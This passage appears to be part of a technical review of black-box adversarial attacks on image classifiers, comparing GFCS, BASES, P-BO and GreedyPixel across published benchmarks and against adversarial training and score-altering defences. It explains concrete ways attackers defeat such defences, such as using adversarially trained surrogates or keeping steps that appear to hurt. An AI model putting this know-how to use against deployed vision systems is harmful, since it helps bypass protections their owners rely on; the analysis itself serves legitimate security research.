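Here y lists the target model's losses on the images queried so far, and y′ lists the surrogate's losses on the same images. The vector k(x) holds the similarity of x to each of those images, and the matrix K holds their similarities to one another. The attacker next queries the image with the highest value of μ + 3σ, which favours images that look promising or lie in unexplored regions. The weight λ sets how much the surrogate counts, and the attacker refits it to the measured losses before every query.

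Suppose λ is 1 and the attacker has queried one image, where the surrogate's loss was −1.0 and the target's was −1.6. The surrogate overestimated the target's loss by 0.6. For a second image with a similarity of 0.5 to the first and a surrogate loss of −0.2, the predicted target loss is −0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.5. P-BO lowers its predictions for similar images after every failure, whereas a GFCS attacker keeps no record of failed steps.

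Cheng and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with an l-infinity bound, a limit of 1,000 queries and ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. The table gives success rates, with the mean number of queries over successful attacks in brackets. Every method except Square Attack searched at a reduced resolution.

| Method | Uses the surrogate | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
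|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Square Attack | no | 76.8% (194) | 97.8% (95) | 71.0% (188) |
| P-RGF | yes | 80.1% (194) | 87.5% (162) | 61.3% (236) |
| Bayesian optimisation alone | no | 94.1% (104) | 98.2% (102) | 86.7% (170) |
| P-BO, λ fixed at 1 | yes | 85.4% (182) | 86.8% (193) | 67.5% (236) |
| P-BO, λ fitted | yes | 94.4% (81) | 98.8% (94) | 88.2% (148) |
| Repeated transfer | yes | 39.8% (55) | 64.8% (102) | 25.6% (96) |

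P-BO clearly beats P-RGF here, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the surrogate, since Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate does nearly as well. Adding the surrogate raises the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points and lowers the mean number of queries by 8% to 22%. With λ fixed at 1, the attack performs worse with the surrogate than without it.

The surrogate is more useful on CIFAR-10. With a bound of 8/255, P-BO succeeded on every image and averaged 14 to 19 queries against three networks, compared with 81 to 93 for Bayesian optimisation alone and 49 to 76 for P-RGF. The fitted λ was about 0.8 by the fifth round on CIFAR-10 but about 0.4 on ImageNet, which suggests that the ImageNet networks resemble one another less.

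P-BO's median on CIFAR-10 was 11 queries for all three networks. Every attack begins with ten random images, so at least half of the attacks had succeeded by the 11th query, the first image the surrogate helped choose. The attacker has learned very little about the target model by then, so this image is close to an ordinary transfer attack. Submitting a transferred image before the ten random ones might have let many of these attacks succeed with a single query.

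The last row of the ImageNet table is relevant to the missing control for BASES. In these runs the attacker repeatedly maximised the surrogate's loss and submitted the results, and used the target model's outputs only to decide when to stop. This succeeded on 39.8% of the Inception-v3 images within 1,000 tries, compared with 94.4% when the outputs also guided the search. Repeated tries therefore don't replace feedback when there is only one surrogate, though they may work much better with twenty.

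Cheng and colleagues cite GFCS among earlier combined attacks, but none of their comparisons includes GFCS or BASES. Leaving out GFCS is a serious gap because it is the obvious test of their argument against local gradients. On Inception-v3 with the same surrogate, Lord and colleagues reported a median of 18 queries for GFCS, while Cheng and colleagues reported 45 for P-BO. The norms differ, so these figures don't show which attack is better.

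GFCS should have the lower median query count wherever surrogate gradients work well, since P-BO rarely finishes before its eleventh query. P-BO could well be better on difficult images, where its record of failed queries is most useful. It also takes more computation, because it chooses each query image by taking 50 gradient steps on the surrogate and the statistical model together, while GFCS computes at most one gradient per query.

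### GFCS under a tight bound

The GreedyPixel paper, which Wang and colleagues revised in 2026, includes GFCS in its comparisons. GreedyPixel is a plain coordinate search. For each pixel, the attacker tries all eight ways of moving its three colour values up or down by the full bound, and keeps the best one if it improves the loss. The attacker uses the surrogate only to order the pixels, starting with those where the surrogate's gradient is largest.

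The test covers untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with an l-infinity bound of 4/255 and a limit of 20,000 queries. At eight queries per pixel, GreedyPixel can visit only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 5%.

| Target model | GFCS | GreedyPixel | Best attack using transfer alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-19 | 71.5% | 84.7% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 42.2% | 60.0% | 19.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.0% | 37.8% | 9.0% |

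These are by far the worst results for GFCS in any of the studies so far. Lord and colleagues reported success rates of at least 98.6% with half the query limit, although under a much looser bound. Changing every value by the full 4/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of only 6.1, about half of what they allowed for images of this size. GFCS also steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign, so the perturbation is uneven and uses less of the allowed change.

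When the attacks succeeded, GFCS used fewer queries than GreedyPixel, with estimated means of about 1,600 and 8,600 on ResNet-50, 700 and 4,300 on VGG-19, and 2,400 and 9,700 on ViT-B/16. The published means for ResNet-50 are much closer, at 12,217 for GFCS and 13,152 for GreedyPixel, but they evidently count each failure as about 20,000 queries. GreedyPixel's averages at higher query limits would otherwise be impossible. GFCS failed on 57.8% of the ResNet-50 images, so failures account for about 11,560 of its mean. Dividing the remaining 657 by the 42.2% success rate gives roughly 1,600 queries per successful attack, and the other estimates were calculated the same way.

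GFCS was several times faster on the images it solved, but GreedyPixel solved more images. With a limit of one or two thousand queries, GFCS would probably have had the higher success rate. Lord and colleagues' tests at a tighter l2 bound followed the same pattern.

The choice of surrogate probably hurt GFCS as well. Wang and colleagues gave all the attacks the same surrogate, a recent convolutional network called ConvNeXt. They also state that GreedyPixel used adversarially trained surrogates, so this ConvNeXt must have been adversarially trained, while the targets were ordinary networks. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples generally transfer much better between networks trained in the same way. When Cheng and colleagues gave P-BO an adversarially trained surrogate on CIFAR-10, the mean number of queries it needed against ResNet-50 rose from 15 to 66.

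GreedyPixel hardly depends on the surrogate. With the pixels in random order, it still succeeded on 54.9% of the ResNet-50 images. Ordering them by the target model's own gradients raised this only to 86.1%, whereas an attack that follows those gradients succeeds on 99.9%. GFCS would therefore improve much more with a good surrogate, which could change the ranking.

GFCS and GreedyPixel both did worst on the vision transformer, so the drop there isn't specific to GFCS. Zheng and colleagues also found ViT-B/16 harder than ResNet-50 or VGG-19 for most of the attacks they tested. But the drop was proportionally larger for GFCS, which fooled VGG-19 on 84% as many images as GreedyPixel did, ResNet-50 on 70% as many and ViT-B/16 on 63% as many. One would expect this if gradients from a convolutional surrogate are less useful against a transformer.

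GreedyPixel is at least as simple as GFCS, so the result doesn't favour elaborate methods. Wang and colleagues list BASES among related attacks but don't test it.

### BASES in BlackboxBench

BlackboxBench has the broadest comparison. It covers 16 score-based attacks, including BASES and P-RGF but not GFCS. Zheng and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, with an l-infinity bound of 0.03 (about 8/255) or an l2 bound of 3. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class.

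The best method overall was MCG, which trains a network in advance to generate perturbations for a given image. P-RGF came close to it. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 under the l-infinity bound, BASES, MCG, P-RGF and CG-Attack, another method that uses surrogates, reached high success rates with the fewest queries.

These results support using surrogates and scores together, but BASES did not stand out. A prior-guided estimator from 2019 did at least as well, and a method that requires substantial training did best. BASES also had nothing like the very large lead over GFCS that Cai and colleagues reported.

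The order within the leading group is limited evidence of which method is better, because untargeted attacks on ordinary networks are easy and almost every method eventually succeeds on most images. At a bound of 32/255, all but one method reached a 100% success rate. At 1/255, the highest rate was 31%, reached by MCG and also by Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. The methods differ mainly at the bounds in between.

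Zheng and colleagues also used each method's published settings where they existed. This is reasonable for a large benchmark, but it favors methods whose default settings happen to be good. P-RGF may have been at a disadvantage, since Lord and colleagues cut its median by more than half with different settings.

### Which rankings hold

Combining surrogates with feedback from the target model outperformed transfer alone wherever these studies tested both. GFCS had more than twice the success rate of the best pure transfer attack on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, even with an unsuitable surrogate. P-BO had more than twice the success rate of repeated transfer on Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16.

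It is much less certain that a method with a surrogate beats a good search without one. In BlackboxBench, P-RGF is well ahead of Square Attack. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, P-RGF has a lower success rate than Square Attack on MobileNet-v2 and ViT-B/16, and Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate beats it on all three networks. Differences in target models and settings are a more likely explanation than the choice of images, because Zheng and colleagues got the same ranking on five random sets of images. The BlackboxBench summary is for ResNet-50, which has many similar networks that can serve as surrogates, while Cheng and colleagues attacked networks less like their surrogate, ResNet-152.

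Lord and colleagues found that a simple attack can beat ODS-RGF in the untargeted setting, and Suya and colleagues found the same in what seems to be the targeted setting. This result may not hold against newer methods. MCG outperformed BASES in the one benchmark here that includes both, and none of these studies compares P-BO with BASES or GFCS.

The evidence that BASES greatly outperforms GFCS still comes from Cai and colleagues' own test, and how BASES ranks against other attacks depends heavily on its pool of surrogates. GFCS needs only one surrogate, but the GreedyPixel results suggest that the surrogate must be suitable.

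Newer papers don't necessarily fill these gaps. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares its attack mainly with transfer attacks, and also with one that uses only the predicted label. Its attack uses scores but no surrogate and has no fixed norm bound, so neither GFCS nor BASES would have been a natural comparison. A direct test would run GFCS, BASES, P-BO and P-RGF with the same surrogates and norm bound, tune each on images not used in the test, and start all four from the same transferred image.

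## 2022 to 2026: adversarially trained targets and altered scores

Nearly all the target models discussed so far had no defence. A model's owner can make these attacks harder through adversarial training, which changes how the network responds to small perturbations, so directions from ordinary surrogates may stop working. The owner can also leave the network unchanged and alter the scores it returns, so that the attacker can't tell which steps help.

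### GFCS against a single-step defence

Lord and colleagues tested GFCS on one adversarially trained network, a version of Inception-v3. They ran untargeted attacks on 800 correctly classified images, using the usual four surrogates. GFCS again needed fewer queries than the other methods.

This success shows little because the defence was weak. The network had trained only on examples from single-step attacks, which compute the gradient once and take one large step. Lord and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that take several steps along the network's own gradients were already known to fool it.

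A network trained against single-step attacks can learn to make its gradient at the original image misleading, so that one step along it fails even though other adversarial examples remain nearby. An attacker who recomputes the gradient after every small step can often find them. The misleading gradient should affect GFCS even less, since GFCS takes its directions from ordinary surrogates and never uses the target's gradient. The test therefore doesn't indicate how GFCS would do against a network that resists multi-step attacks.

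### BASES against stronger adversarial training

*RobustBlack*, first released in December 2024 and since revised, tests BASES on such networks but does not include GFCS. BASES had ten ordinary ImageNet surrogates and made up to 20 weight updates per image, which takes 41 queries in the published procedure. The table gives its success rates on two ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training.

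| l-infinity bound | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4/255 | 81.08% | 2.83% |
| 8/255 | 96.06% | 5.09% |
| 16/255 | 99.56% | 13.76% |

Even with four times the perturbation, BASES did far worse on the adversarially trained network than on the standard one at the tightest bound. The two networks have the same architecture, so the drop must come from the training.

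An appendix to the revised version wrongly expands BASES as "Boundary Attack on Surrogate Embedding Space" and describes a different kind of attack. But the settings it lists, such as the number of surrogates and the step for the weights, belong to Cai and colleagues' method, so the experiments appear to have used the right code.

AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that mostly use the target's own gradients, fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 43.84% of images at 4/255, about 15 times as many as BASES. The low success rate of BASES therefore doesn't mean that adversarial examples are rare.

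Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, reached 16.05% on the same network, but it had up to 1,000 queries per image, so the comparison isn't a fair test of efficiency. Extra queries can't fully explain the higher result, though, because TREMBA, whose generator learns from ordinary surrogates, made about 4,000 queries and reached only 3.56%.

BASES also gained little over attacks that ignore the target's scores. TI-FGSM, a transfer attack that smooths the gradient of a single surrogate, fooled the network on 2.81% of images at 4/255. At 16/255, it fooled the network on 15.61% of images in one experiment and 17.95% in another, both higher than the rate for BASES. Against this target, smoothing the perturbation helped more than adding nine surrogates and searching over their weights.

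Another target in *RobustBlack* combines an adversarially trained network with a standard one. AutoAttack fooled it on 25.48% of images, the lowest rate for any target in the test. But BASES fooled it on 4.77% at 4/255, its highest rate on any of the nine defended targets. A likely reason is that the images BASES produced still fooled the standard network.

### When no weights work

A BASES attacker can submit only the images that the inner loop produces. If x*(w) is the image made with weights w, and L_v is the target model's margin loss, the attack must fail whenever

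$$\max_w L_v\big(x^*(w)\big) < 0$$

In that case, no weighting of the pool gives a perturbation that works, and further queries can't find one.

Suppose an image has three pixel values, each of which the attacker may change by 0.1. The target's loss is −0.05, with slopes of 0.1, 0.1 and 1. One surrogate responds only to the first value and another only to the second, both with positive slopes. However the attacker weights the surrogates, it can raise only the first two values, which brings the target's loss to −0.03 at best. Raising the third value by 0.1 would bring the loss to +0.05, but neither surrogate responds to that value. Square Attack could find this change because it doesn't use surrogates.

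*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* calls for a diverse pool of surrogate models. Ten normally trained networks with different architectures may not be diverse enough if they all rely on patterns that adversarial training has made the target insensitive to.

Gradient measurements in *RobustBlack* support this explanation. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the gradients of adversarially trained targets were more similar to those of adversarially trained surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates. This was true even when the target and the adversarially trained surrogate had very different architectures and sizes.

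Doubling the number of queries at 16/255 raised BASES's success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 13.76% to 14.05%. Across all nine defended targets, the gain was at most 0.3 percentage points. TREMBA gained between 3.8 and 5.7 points when its queries doubled, and reached 37.78% on the ResNet-50. Ordinary surrogates therefore contain some useful information about these targets, but the BASES search uses little of it.

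The search again barely changes the weights, so these results don't prove that every weighting fails. Each weight starts at 0.1, and if the attacker goes through the surrogates in order, 20 updates leave it between about 0.09 and 0.11. With 40 updates, the range is still only about 0.08 to 0.12. A search with larger steps could test whether a very uneven weighting does better.

Extra gradient steps didn't help either. When BASES took 40 inner steps per image instead of 10, its success rate at 4/255 was 2.56%, compared with 2.83% originally. Longer optimisation may explain much of what BASES achieves on ordinary targets, but here it only fitted the image more closely to surrogates that were a poor match for the target.

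GFCS's fallback would give an attacker more directions to try. But these help only if the surrogate's coimage contains a direction whose cosine with the target's gradient is above the break-even value calculated earlier, about 0.08 for a 224 by 224 image. Measuring this cosine for ordinary surrogates and adversarially trained targets would be useful.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

An attacker can also download adversarially trained networks and use them as surrogates. *RobustBlack* tests BASES with two of them, a wide residual network and a vision transformer called Swin-B. The table compares the results at 4/255 with those for the ordinary pool.

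| Target model | AutoAttack | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard ResNet-50 | – | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 1.16% | 12.02% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | 25.98% | 1.26% | 12.55% |

On Swin-L, the success rate rose tenfold. The 12.55% success rate, which *RobustBlack* treats as modest, is nearly half of AutoAttack's. The defence is therefore much weaker against an attacker who has suitable surrogates.

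The surrogates were especially favourable for attacking Swin-L because they included Swin-B, a smaller version from the same study with similar adversarial training. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, which is less closely related to the surrogates, BASES reached less than a quarter of AutoAttack's success rate. A simple momentum attack using only the wide residual network did slightly better than BASES on ResNet-18, at 12.44%, and reached 8.94% on Swin-L. The extra success of BASES on Swin-L may therefore come from having Swin-B in the pool, with little contribution from the weight search.

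The large drop on the standard ResNet-50 probably occurred because the adversarially trained networks replaced the ordinary pool. *RobustBlack* is slightly ambiguous about this, because it mentions both adding Swin-B for ensemble attacks and keeping the ordinary pool for BASES. The most natural reading is that Swin-B joined the wide residual network, while the ordinary pool served for comparison. The results fit this reading, because the momentum attack using only the wide residual network fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 15.96% of images, close to the 17.94% for BASES. If the ten ordinary surrogates had still been there, the weight search should have been able to give little weight to the unhelpful networks, and the success rate should have stayed much closer to 81.08%.

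The experiment therefore doesn't test whether BASES can pick the right surrogates from a mixed pool. It can in principle, but only very slowly with the published settings. In a pool of ten ordinary and two adversarially trained surrogates, the two adversarially trained ones start with a sixth of the total weight. Twenty updates spread over the whole pool would raise their share to only about a fifth, even if every update favoured them. Reaching one half would take about 100 updates, or 200 queries, that raised only those two weights.

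Equal starting weights could also give the surrogates unequal influence. Adversarially trained networks tend to have smaller gradients because small input changes usually affect their outputs less. Unless the attacker scaled all the gradients to the same length, the ordinary surrogates could determine most of the sign steps, as YOLOv3 did in the object-detection attacks.

Mixed pools should suit GFCS better, because an unhelpful gradient wastes only two queries before the attacker tries the next surrogate. A BASES attacker could get a similar benefit by keeping two separate pools and submitting an image from each before starting the search. With either approach, the attacker wouldn't need to know in advance how the target was trained.

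The drop from 81.08% to 17.94% also supports the earlier explanation of GFCS's poor results in the GreedyPixel comparison, where the surrogate and targets apparently had the same mismatch.

### How altered scores mislead a search

GFCS keeps a step only if the target's loss appears to rise, while BASES compares the losses of two images. A defence can interfere with both by changing the scores without changing the predicted class, though ordinary users then get less accurate confidence scores.

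Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, analyse an earlier defence of this kind called AAA, short for "Adversarial Attack on Attackers". Its simplest version changes the correct class's lead over the runner-up, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed. It divides the possible leads into intervals and reverses the order within each. For a true lead m and intervals of length τ, the displayed lead is

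$$D(m) = 2\left\lfloor \frac{m}{\tau} \right\rfloor\tau + \tau - m$$

With τ = 6, a true lead of 5 appears as 1 and a true lead of 4 appears as 2, so a GFCS attacker rejects a step that reduces the true lead from 5 to 4. If the opposite step increases the true lead to 5.5, the displayed lead falls to 0.5, so the attacker keeps that step and moves away from success. In BASES, the same reversal would make the attacker keep the worse of two sets of weights.

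This defence is easy to beat once the attacker knows about it, because the attacker can keep the steps that appear to hurt the attack. A second version, AAA-sine, uses a wavy curve that reverses the order in some places and preserves it in others. Fu and colleagues get round it by switching between keeping the steps that appear to hurt and keeping those that appear to help whenever the search stalls. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, describe nearly the same countermeasure, which they call the Pendulum attack.

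Fu and colleagues' own defence sets the displayed lead using one of two lines, depending on which narrow band the true lead falls in. As the attack makes progress, the displayed lead falls along one line but rises along the other. With their settings, a true lead of 4 appears as 0.6, while a true lead of 3 appears as 3.9. An attacker who has an image with a true lead of 4 will therefore reject one with a true lead of 3, although it is closer to success. Accepting increases in the displayed lead instead of decreases doesn't solve the problem, because the next band may use the other line.

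They tested the defences on three networks with 1,000 ImageNet images, an l-infinity bound of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. The only attack was Square Attack, in its original form and three variants. One variant switches direction after repeated failures, and the other two sometimes accept a step that appears worse. The table shows the share of images that one network, RegNet-Y, still classified correctly.

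| Defence | Original Square Attack | Most successful version |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| AAA, simple version | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA-sine | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 66.3% |

None of these attacks uses a surrogate. Fu and colleagues chose Square Attack because they consider it the strongest score-based attack in BlackboxBench, although BASES and other attacks with surrogates also did well there. The 66.3% figure therefore measures resistance to one type of random search and may not hold for GFCS or BASES.

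Dashtbani and colleagues propose a simpler defence, which multiplies all the class scores by a random factor. This preserves their order and therefore the predicted class. Suppose a step raises the true loss from −0.6 to −0.5. If the random factors are 0.8 before the step and 1.2 after it, the attacker sees −0.48 followed by −0.60 and rejects the improvement.

They tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including Square Attack, and found that random scaling greatly reduced success rates. Their review of earlier score-based attacks covers only methods that don't use surrogates. They also considered an attacker who averages repeated queries to remove the randomness. An attacker can still do this, but every comparison then takes more queries. If a GFCS attacker averaged ten queries per image, testing a step in both directions would take 20 queries instead of two.

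### What the attacker can still see

Both 2026 defences still report the model's predicted class accurately, so an attacker can tell when an attack has succeeded. According to both papers, the defences don't stop attacks that use only the label. They also don't stop the part of a surrogate-based attack that works by transfer.

This part is large for BASES, since the attack makes its first image without comparing scores, and that image often succeeds on ordinary targets. If that image fails, an attacker who suspects altered scores can choose the weights using another network's scores, which worked well in the label-only experiment from 2022. These defences should therefore reduce BASES's success on ordinary targets much less than they reduce Square Attack's.

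GFCS depends more on the scores because it usually has to accept several steps in a row. It can still choose which two classes to compare, because random scaling preserves the whole ranking, and Fu and colleagues change only the top class's score, which leaves the same class in second place.

Its long steps should also make random scaling less effective. In the earlier linear example, a good surrogate gradient raises the loss from −5 to −3.8, −2.6, −1.4 and −0.2 before the final step succeeds. Random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 can make the first two improvements look like failures, but not the third, because −2.6 appears as −2.08 or lower and −1.4 as −1.68 or higher. A wider range of factors would hide larger improvements, but it should hinder Square Attack and other random searches more, because they usually gain much less per step.

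Altered scores could be a more effective defense when the target is adversarially trained. Adversarial images made with ordinary surrogates rarely transfer to such a network, so the attacker depends more on finding small improvements through queries. A useful test would run GFCS and BASES against adversarial training and altered scores, separately and together, with both ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates.
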